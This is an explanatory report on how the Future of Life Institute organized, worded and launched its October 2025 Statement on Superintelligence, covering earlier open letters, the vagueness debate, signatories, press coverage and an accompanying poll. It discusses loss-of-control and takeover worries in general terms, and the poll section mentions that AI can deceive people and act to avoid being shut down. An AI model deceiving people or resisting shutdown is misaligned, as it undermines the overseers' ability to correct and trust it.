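# How the Future of Life Institute Organized and Launched the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

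## The organizers and their reasons for a new statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of thirty words. More than 700 people had signed it before its release, including AI scientists, faith leaders, politicians and actors. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". FLI had organized an earlier mass open letter on AI in March 2023, but the companies it addressed carried on as before.

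FLI's short preamble to the call defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...". The launch press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), now dated March 2026 on FLI's website, uses "most" instead of "essentially all". Under either definition, superintelligence is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is about as capable as a person in all areas.

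Nobody had built a superintelligence in October 2025, but some companies said they intended to. FLI's preamble mentions "many leading AI companies" without naming any. TIME pointed to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose head, Sam Altman, had described it as a "superintelligence research company". The following week, a public radio host interviewing Tegmark, FLI's president, also named Meta.

### FLI and its two leaders

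Five people founded FLI in 2014, and it now has just over 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. Elon Musk funded its first grant program in AI safety soon after the founding. A much larger gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave tokens worth about $665 million without conditions. Part of that gift serves as an endowment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, FLI takes no money from Big Tech, companies trying to build AGI, or governments. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach, which was somewhat more than it paid its own staff. It did little fundraising that year and covered the shortfall from its endowment. FLI lists no separate cost for the Statement.

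A donor who gives money on those terms has no control over the campaigns it pays for, and Buterin has since publicly distanced himself from them. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* reported that he posted a long clarification on X in March 2026. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he worried that large-scale political campaigning for AI safety might end in authoritarianism or set off a worldwide backlash.

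Two physicists, both among FLI's five founders, led the organization at the time of the launch. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who does research on AI, was president. Anthony Aguirre was executive director; Communications of the ACM lists him as a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

Tegmark bases his case for stopping on an idea he credits to Alan Turing in 1951, that intelligence gives power, so people who build machines smarter than themselves should expect the machines to end up in charge. In an interview five days after the launch, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he compared this to a zoo, where the tigers are in the cages because humans are smarter, not stronger. He would instead build "tools", systems that people can control, to cure cancer or prevent traffic deaths. He had taken this position before.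 When a US congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, Tegmark (2024) replied that the country would be safer building "Tool AI", and a Future of Life Institute newsletter quoted him calling an AGI race "a suicide race".

Tegmark answers the objection that nobody can stop a technology this profitable by pointing to human cloning, which scientists and the public found repugnant, then stigmatized, then banned. The example shows that a taboo can hold, but it is weaker evidence that one can hold against large financial interests. Cloning never had an industry investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, the figure Aguirre gives for AI.

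That figure comes from the fullest statement of FLI's thinking that year, a long essay dated 5 March. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, locates the danger where three properties meet in one system: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of them he would keep and improve as tools. To stop anyone combining all three at a human level or above, he proposed that governments

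- measure and report the computing power that goes into training and running AI;
- cap that computing power, by law and through security features in the chips;
- hold developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm;
- demand stronger guarantees of safety and control as systems grow more capable.

None of this got into the Statement, but its two conditions take their general form from Aguirre's. He allowed that people might one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, but only after they had the scientific understanding to do it safely, and only as a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole.

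He also thought the political and social will was missing, and he expected it to come from "widespread realization of the real implications of what we are doing". Seven months later he told TIME, in nearly the same words, that only "widespread realization among society at all its levels" was likely to stop the companies. The Statement was an attempt to build the will to carry out the policy in the essay.

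### Three earlier appeals

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If they would not pause, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Within days, FLI had to explain in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research. The signers included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people signed, though false names got onto the list early on.

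No pause followed, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that if anything the companies had "sped up". He contrasted this with government activity: President Biden's executive order on AI, a UK summit where 28 countries signed a declaration on safe development, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to know how much of this activity the letter caused, but it did not prompt the AI Act, which the European Commission had already proposed in 2021.

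Tegmark judged the letter by a different standard. Six months after it came out, he told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to be able to voice their anxiety without being called Luddites. That standard is more forgiving than the one in the letter's text, but the letter did well by it, and Tegmark could point to Senate hearings. When Albergotti asked whether there should be another letter soon, Tegmark answered that the specific proposals were already out and that policymakers now had to act. The Statement two years later looks like a concession that policymakers had not done enough.

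The second appeal of 2023 came from a different organization, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), on 30 May. The CAIS statement is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as well as Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed. CAIS had a purpose close to Tegmark's. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble about how difficult it can be "to voice concerns" over the most severe risks. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking at the statement very carefully. The statement didn't call for any specific action,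 so lab heads could sign it and continue building AI, as several did.

Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides people who worry about AI into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, safely. Camp B wants nobody to race to build it. Tegmark saw a problem with the CAIS statement: people from both camps had signed it, so politicians could not use it to tell which camp an expert belonged to. He wrote that making the difference visible was "a key goal" of the 2025 statement, and that turning the statement into law could wait until the political will existed.

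Several readers of the post disliked the division. One objected that it left out his own position, which was to push hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. He fits neither camp well, and his view is common enough that the Statement probably sorts people less cleanly than Tegmark hoped. It still separates those who will publicly ask for a prohibition from those who won't, including the heads of the leading US labs, whom Tegmark invited to sign.

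A third appeal, again from other organizations, came out a month before the Statement. On 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA, 2025) ran it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The call urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or people must never use it for, with robust enforcement. It did not specify what those things should be. More than 200 prominent people signed it at launch. At least five of them, Hinton, Bengio, Stephen Fry, Yuval Noah Harari and Mary Robinson, also signed the Statement.

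The Red Lines organizers, however, gave governments a deadline for agreeing on limits without specifying what the limits should be, while FLI named one thing to prohibit but set no deadline and addressed no one in particular. Diplomacy was also unlikely to succeed that autumn. Days after Ressa spoke, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies.

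### Why October 2025

The organizers said they were acting again because, in Aguirre's words, "time is running out." They told TIME they believed superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years.

That was their view in October 2025, and it was at the short end of the estimates FLI gave the public that month. Hardin wrote in the press release that leading experts thought such systems were "less than ten years away". Tegmark told The World that estimates ran to two, five or ten years, and that he was "very humble" about which was right. In March, Aguirre had cited forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site he co-founded, who put a 25% chance on AGI, by some definition, within one to two years. Superintelligence on the same schedule would require even faster progress than that already fast forecast. The words "could" and "as little as" present this only as a possibility, and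 someone who fears the outcome as much as Aguirre does can want to act early without thinking it likely.

Tegmark was already alarmed in September 2023, when he told Albergotti that the latest prediction for AGI was 2026, with superintelligence to follow within a year. Short timelines alone would have justified a new letter in 2024 just as well. The companies' vocabulary had changed more recently. Altman's phrase "superintelligence research company" dates from June 2025, and FLI began its case in the preamble with the companies' own stated goal.

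The other reason for the Statement was that people were not voicing beliefs they already held. "The beliefs are already there," Aguirre told TIME, but he did not see "people feeling free to state their beliefs out loud". In the preamble, FLI gives its aim as "common knowledge", meaning that people who oppose the race to superintelligence also know how many others do. Tegmark wrote that someone at a top AI company had told him he would sign if he did not fear the professional consequences, and Tegmark offered to hold such signatures back until enough colleagues had joined. An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the Statement replied under the post that colleagues should feel free to sign and that he did not believe they would suffer for it. One serving member of OpenAI's technical staff, Leo Gao, did sign. That is some evidence for the employee's view, though a single signature is also what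 one would expect if most people were afraid.

By then FLI was itself accusing OpenAI of intimidation, saying that the company had subpoenaed it and its president in retaliation for their calls for oversight of AI. Others made the same complaint. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), published a week before the launch, reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company had suspicions about who was funding its critics. He denied the charge of intimidation, and The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his explanation that the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence for the Musk case.

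Musk had paid for FLI's first grants and signed the pause letter, so FLI could not say, as the nonprofit Encode could, that he had never funded it. But a gift from about a decade earlier is weak evidence that he was directing FLI in 2025, and FLI says he has no influence on its positions. Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre gave the subpoenas as a reason for the Statement when they spoke to TIME and The World. FLI's website dates the Statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its release. If that date is right, the text existed before the quarrel peaked in October.

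## Wording the statement and recruiting the first signatories

FLI asked people to agree to a single sentence, which it placed below a four-sentence preamble. The preamble begins with the benefits of AI "tools", then describes AI companies' goal of superintelligence and lists concerns about that goal: economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, dignity and control, national security risks, and human extinction. Signatories did not have to share all of these concerns or say which they held.

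### What the thirty words ask for

The prohibition applies to the "development" of superintelligence, so a company that built one and kept it in its own laboratory would still violate it. This is stricter than the rules for medicines, which Tegmark often cites as a model and under which a company can develop a drug before a regulator approves it for sale.

FLI joined the two conditions with "and", so either scientists or the public could block development even if the other group approved. The words "not lifted before" make the conditions a minimum, since nobody would have to lift the prohibition once both were met. Scientists would have to agree that development "will be done safely", which requires judging how developers will behave as well as whether a safe method exists.

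FLI did not say who would enforce the prohibition, or whether it would be a national law or a treaty. It did not say which scientists would count towards a consensus or how many dissenters would break it. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them. The pause letter had at least named a technical threshold and a minimum length for the pause, and Aguirre's essay had proposed caps on computing power.

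FLI also gave different definitions of what it wanted to prohibit. In the press release, Hardin changed the preamble's "essentially all" cognitive tasks to "most" and omitted the word "significantly", so any margin over humans would qualify. TIME attributed a third definition to the organizers, a system that can surpass human performance on "all useful tasks", which seems to include physical work.

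The press release sets the lowest bar for superintelligence, and the choice of definition affects which systems count. Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected one by about 2030 and thought it would do a lot of good. It might count as a superintelligence under Hardin's definition but not under the preamble's, if people still beat it at enough other things. The preamble appears above the signatures, so its definition is the fairest one to hold signers to.

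### The dispute over vagueness

According to TIME, the text was short so that a broad and diverse set of people would sign it. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate held the month after the launch, Tegmark confirmed that he had left out the detail on purpose, saying that "the vagueness was not a bug, but a feature". He compared the Statement to early calls for a law against child pornography. People agreed on some kind of ban before anyone had settled the age limit or the legal wording, and their agreement gave experts a reason to work those out.

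Ball had attacked this approach as soon as the Statement appeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, collected the argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that a ban would need global coordination, and that a global body strong enough to enforce it would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

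Krishnan's label is hard to reconcile with his own forecast. As Mowshowitz pointed out, Krishnan did not expect even AGI any time soon, in which case a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years. Mowshowitz's reply is weaker against Ball, who worried that regulators would ban systems too early. In the debate, Ball imagined them allowing GPT-6 and then forbidding GPT-7 because it looked too scary.

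The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of values, arguing that people can first establish that many of them care about something and then come up with specific plans. He also questioned whether a ban had to take the form Ball assumed, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing.

Ball accepted a comparison with the abolition of slavery, and said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed. He had assumed that the Statement included the conditions as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz had assumed the same, and doubted that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban.

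Ball's position is more consistent than it looks, because a permanent ban can pass as a moral declaration that nobody will try to administer, while a conditional ban requires somebody to judge whether its conditions have been met. His paraphrase, "until proven safe", is stricter than FLI's wording, which asks for consensus and not proof, but his point about research still holds. Scientists need evidence to reach a consensus, and Ball argued in the debate that they can only get it by building "at least big parts" of a superintelligence under controlled conditions. If development is illegal, a specially licensed group would have to do that work, and it would then hold a monopoly. FLI did not include a research exemption in the Statement. In his comment for the press release, Yoshua Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design AI that is incapable of harming people, so he evidently expected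 some research to continue, though he did not say how much of a superintelligence they could build in the process.

Tegmark replied to Ball that people had rightly called for a ban on child labor without first defining "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. He preferred practical, incremental work. Tegmark's example shows that a vague demand can come before a good law. It is less useful for judging whether a good law on superintelligence is possible, because campaigners against child labor could point to children working in factories, while nobody in 2025 could point to a superintelligence.

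When Shapira asked Tegmark how he would define superintelligence in a law, Tegmark said the law would not need to define it. Companies would instead have to show independent experts that a powerful system would not cause certain harms, such as overthrowing the government or helping terrorists make bioweapons. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and noted in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. That was a fair point, but the AI researcher Stuart Russell had already read the Statement this way when he signed it. He wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

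Other signers interpreted the statement differently or wanted different wording. A blogger who signed later, after holding off on earlier "pause AI" appeals, called it a pause in Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed even though he would have written a different text. One signer, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, wanted the prohibition to cover AGI too. Another reader replied that there probably wasn't enough agreement for that yet, and that this statement had a different purpose.

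Alexander and Tegmark seem right that people can usefully declare what they oppose before they agree on a law, and people who would have argued for weeks over a longer text could sign this short one. But a legislator who reads the list can't tell which law the signers would support. Ball predicted that many of the signers had vaguer concerns about AI than Tegmark's, and that they would use a regulator to block harmless systems, for instance to protect jobs. Tegmark agreed that they had signed for "many different reasons".

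### Who signed first

The advance signatories whom FLI and the press named most often came from these groups:

- AI scientists: Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Russell.
- Other scientists and Nobel laureates: the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons.
- National security: Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Jon Wolfsthal, formerly of the National Security Council.
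- Faith: Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the US evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim.
- Business: Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson.
- Arts and public life: the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, the author Yuval Noah Harari, and Prince Harry and Meghan.
- Politics and political media: the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley, several British and European parliamentarians, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

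Both FLI and TIME counted five Nobel laureates. Hardin's press release lists four under that heading (Fihn, Wilczek, Mather and Acemoğlu) and places the fifth, Hinton, who won the 2024 physics prize, with the AI pioneers. Fihn's inclusion is doubtful because the 2017 Peace Prize went to her organization, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and not to her personally. FLI material from a later event nevertheless calls her "the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize laureate". Excluding her leaves four individual winners, of whom only Hinton won for work on AI.

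FLI wanted breadth more than expertise among the signatories. Tegmark told O'Brien (2025), for the Associated Press story *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, that past arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now "gone very mainstream". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* says that critics used to dismiss worries about superintelligence because they lacked mainstream scientific and public support. A list with scientists at the top and actors further down addresses both objections. An actor's signature is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, but it helps if the aim is to show ordinary people that others share their view.

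In the debate with Ball, Tegmark explained why some of the groups had signed. He said Mullen saw losing control of AI as a national security threat, whether a foreign power or a machine overthrew the government. Bannon feared that American workers would become obsolete and then depend on handouts. Faith leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, and some objected to atheists in San Francisco building a new god. This is Tegmark's account, not the signers' own, but each reason matches an item in the preamble's list of worries. Whether or not FLI wrote the list with these people in mind, they could each find a reason to sign that they already believed in.

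The choice of Bannon and Beck looks the most tactical. O'Brien interpreted their presence as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's Make America Great Again movement, at a time when Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. FLI listed both men above Rice and Mullen on its front page, directly after the scientists and the two businessmen. The best-known US politicians and former officials on the list, such as Rice and Crowley, were Democrats, and FLI relied mainly on media figures for the Republican side. Krishnan's reaction suggests that Bannon's name did not win over the White House staff.

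### How FLI approached them

Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major US AI developers, but none of them signed. When O'Brien asked whether he had contacted Elon Musk again, Tegmark said he had not expected the chief executives to sign. He said he sympathized with them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that none could stop while the others carried on. He hoped to stigmatize the race until the US government stepped in.

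Among less senior company employees, the best-known signer was Leo Gao of OpenAI. Lab employees later signed a different text in large numbers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 these employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. That fits Aguirre's view that people already held such beliefs but did not feel free to state them. But they were asking for much less than a prohibition, and nine months later, so the comparison can't show that fear kept them from signing in 2025.

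Much less is public about how FLI recruited everyone else. Tegmark said he "spent a lot of time talking to many of the initial signatories". In the comments they gave FLI for the launch, the signers explained why they signed, but not who asked them or when. It is also unclear whether any of them saw a draft or changed its wording. Kokotajlo, for example, had to guess what the authors meant by the conditions.

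The only clue to the timing is the date of 22 September 2025 on the Future of Life Institute's page of open letters. FLI could plausibly have collected more than 700 signatures in the month between then and the release, but the date does not prove that collection began that day. It could be the day somebody finished the text or created the web page, or a mistake for 22 October. FLI's dates are not generally reliable. The launch press release, for example, is dated March 2026.

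### A different method in New Orleans

FLI used a different method for its next big text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which grew out of several workshops and was released on 4 March 2026. The largest workshop was a closed meeting of about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) places the meeting in early January, but FLI's copy of the declaration gives the dates 26–28 January.

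Tegmark again did much of the inviting. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, told Nguyen that Tegmark had asked him to New Orleans and to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, said her union had spent months talking to Tegmark. She missed the meeting but helped draft the text. Guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into a room of church leaders, conservative academics, union officials and progressive organizers.

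FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had watched corporate interests come to dominate other conferences. For the Statement, by contrast, Tegmark had written to the chief executives.

Aguirre opened the meeting by asking the participants to produce a declaration by the end of it. They approved 33 principles, each with the support of at least 94% of participants. That figure may overstate the agreement between political opponents, because FLI had chosen the guests and nobody has published how many proposals failed. FLI wrote the preamble itself.

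One of the 33 principles repeats the Statement's prohibition and both of its conditions, with a small change. It requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, rather than that it "will" be. The new wording is easier to satisfy because scientists no longer have to judge whether a particular developer can be trusted to use the safe method.

The Declaration also partly tests Ball's prediction that people would not want to sign anything concrete. It calls for off-switches, independent review before anyone develops certain highly autonomous systems, and criminal penalties for some executives. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore, Kim, Bengio and Russell as endorsers. So a good part of the coalition stayed on when FLI asked for more, although the Declaration still names no regulator and its signers agree only "with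 the spirit" of the principles.

Working through organizations brought in unions and churches with their own members, which collecting individual signatures could not have done. It also made mistakes easier, and FLI at first told Nguyen that the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, had signed. The signer was actually a separate body, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The institute added its own statement that work must be central to any debate about AI and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable.

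By late 2026 the Declaration's website listed 313 organizations and more than 900 individuals. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, was among the first four individuals named. He had thus endorsed, at least in spirit, a prohibition that no chief executive of a major US developer would sign as a standalone statement.

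## Releasing the statement to the press with a poll

FLI gave reporters the Statement together with a press release, a dedicated website and a new opinion poll. Coverage began overnight in the United States. In New York time, the order was:

- Tuesday 21 October: NBC News asked the White House for comment.
- Wednesday 22 October, 12:01 am: Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) appeared.
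- 1:52 am: Storyboard18's *Prince Harry, Meghan join global call to ban ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2025) followed from India.
- 5:23 am: The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) carried a story from the French news agency AFP.
- 8:56 am: Fortune published *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025).
- 9:34 am: Fortune also ran the Associated Press story by O'Brien.
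- 6:48 pm: Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) appeared.

This looks like an embargo, an agreement that journalists given material in advance will not publish before a set time. NBC knew about the Statement the day before, and one minute past midnight is a typical time for an embargo to end. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for Ban on AI Superintelligence* (2025) includes an interview that Tegmark probably gave before midnight, since a copy containing it ran in Asia while it was still night in New York. None of these stories mentions an embargo, though, so the evidence is circumstantial. Midnight in New York was 6 am in Paris, early enough for that day's news in Europe as well as the United States.

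### The press kit and the interviews

Hardin's release includes quotes from eleven signers, as well as from Tegmark and Aguirre, so a reporter could quote a prince, an actor and a Turing Award winner without contacting any of them. Nolan used the quotes from Bengio, Stephen Fry and Tegmark, along with the poll figures. O'Brien used those from Prince Harry, Russell and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

News coverage also attributed language from the release to the Statement, though the signers had not agreed to it. AFP's story, which also ran as SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), quotes a sentence from the release as if it came from the open letter. That sentence asks for technology that is "reliably safe and controllable" but omits the Statement's requirement of scientific consensus. Nolan wrote that the letter includes an accusation that companies are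 working without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent. That accusation appears in the release, but not in the Statement or its preamble.

The website has the statement's text, a signature counter and an address for the press. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, it also displayed comments by well-known people who had not signed, including Altman, Amodei and Musk. Gizmodo ended its article with Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence.

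Tegmark and Aguirre divided the interviews. Aguirre spoke to TIME and NBC, mostly about consent. He told NBC, in an interview quoted in Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, that AI companies, their founders and the economic system had chosen this path and that "no one's really asked almost anybody else". He told TIME that a few very wealthy companies were building these systems while a very large number of people would prefer a different path.

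Tegmark spoke to the Associated Press, AFP and Bloomberg, and talked more about who had signed. He told Bloomberg that the signers were united by being "all humans, not machines", and that he was excited to see the concern "getting out of the nerd bubble". He was also careful not to antagonize David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had opposed regulation he considered burdensome. Tegmark had good reason to be polite, since he wanted the US government to step in and end the race. He said the two were in touch and that he had never felt Sacks was "salivating about building a digital overlord".

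### What the poll asked

FLI commissioned the poll from Bryson Gillette, which surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, recruiting them by text message and from a panel. The firm weighted the sample to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. FLI's results page, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is dated 19 October, three days before the launch. FLI said in its press release that it published the poll "concurrently" with the Statement, while Bloomberg called the poll "recently released".

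Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the descriptions that respondents read. Expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. Respondents also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. They then read that proponents see "enormous benefits" and critics see "extreme risks".

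The pollster asked people to rate six benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it, and six risks as reasons not to. Two-thirds called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and about as many called possible human extinction a good reason not to. Another 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and the negatives in the question probably confused others.

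On whether and how companies should develop the two kinds of AI, respondents answered as follows:

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

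The figures for normal business processes are the pollster's totals for people in favor, 17% and 16%, minus the 5% in the last row. About 4% of respondents are missing from each column, presumably because they were unsure.

Bryson Gillette called the people in the first two rows "not bought in" and those in the last two "bought in". The Statement's second condition is "strong public buy-in", so FLI seems to have designed the poll partly to show that this condition was unmet. Only 16% were bought in on superhuman AI, so the condition was unmet on any reasonable reading. We can't tell from the poll what percentage would have satisfied FLI.

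### The 64% and the 95%

The 64% in the press release combines the 30% who would never develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would wait until it is shown to be safe. Adding them is a fair way to count the people who oppose building it now. But Hardin's release describes all 64% as wanting to wait for "scientific agreement" on safety, although nearly half of them rejected the technology altogether. Only the 34% hold a view like the Statement's, and the pollster's summary of their answer mentions confirmation of safety without specifying that it must come from scientists.

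TIME and Nolan repeated the combined figure as support for waiting. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gave the two parts separately, which was more precise than TIME or Fortune. It also disclosed that FLI is a donor to Transformer's publisher, and that funding is a reason to discount its conclusion that the divide between the public and the people in charge had "never been clearer".

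Like FLI's poll, a separate one with different wording found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to stop or wait. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 US adults wanted developers to pause work on AI that could outdo people at most things, so that stricter rules could come first. Only 16% were against. Verasight ran its poll in July and August, so FLI was probably wrong to believe that its own was the first large public survey on this subject.

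Tegmark went much further in the press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He could get this number by counting everyone except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But the 95% includes the 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. Competition between companies is a normal business process, so many of these people may be content with the race as it is. The 95% also includes everyone who was unsure or gave an ambiguous answer. The poll supports saying that few Americans want development as quickly as possible, and that 64% oppose it under current conditions.

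Hardin's release has a related problem. It describes the 5% as supporters of "the current status quo of unregulated development", but the answer they chose was about speed. Bryson Gillette asked separately about "unrestricted development" of advanced AI and found more support for it. 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported it, as did 39% of daily AI users and 39% of people who scored low on a test of what AI can currently do. Low scorers were 15% of the sample, so their support alone comes to nearly 6% of all respondents.

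These answers were not firm, though. In the same set of questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Among AI workers, heavy regulation was the most popular option, even though half also supported unrestricted development. People seem to have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, which is a reason to be cautious about both the 73% and the 52%.

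FLI also reported that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. The test scores support this, as 72% of high scorers did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so someone who had read alarming news about AI would do better on the test. Respondents who *described themselves* as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, and 46% supported it.

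NBC's own poll asked about AI in general and found people almost evenly divided, with 44% expecting AI to improve their lives and 42% expecting it to make their futures worse. This is compatible with FLI's poll, since a person can look forward to better medical software and still oppose superintelligence, which is the distinction FLI was trying to draw. The NBC result is evidence against reading FLI's poll as a general rejection of AI. On its results page, FLI cited two surveys with more negative results. Quinnipiac found that 44% expected more harm than good and 38% the opposite, while YouGov found that 40% expected a negative impact and 29% a positive one.

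### What the coverage stressed

Of fifteen headlines from the launch coverage, seven name Prince Harry and an eighth names Meghan. FLI's press release, at least as it now reads, mentions neither of them in its headline or subheading. The subheading starts with Bengio and Hinton and goes on to Bannon and Beck. Editors chose to feature Harry themselves, and several paired him with Bannon, as in The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance*.

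Outlets also gave the same story quite different headlines. AFP's text ran under "Celebrities, AI giants" on one site and "AI experts, politicians" on another. Fortune headlined the Associated Press story with a warning about AI that "destroys the world", while CBS ran nearly the same text as *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* (CBS News). Reuters led with Bannon and Beck in Dastin's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, and said their support could reflect growing unease about AI among the populist right.

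Fourteen of the fifteen headlines mention a ban, a halt or opposition to development, so the famous names did not keep the headlines from reporting the demand. A few of the fourteen leave out celebrities, such as CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. The remaining headline, from The Decoder, presented the launch as the return of the group behind the pause letter.

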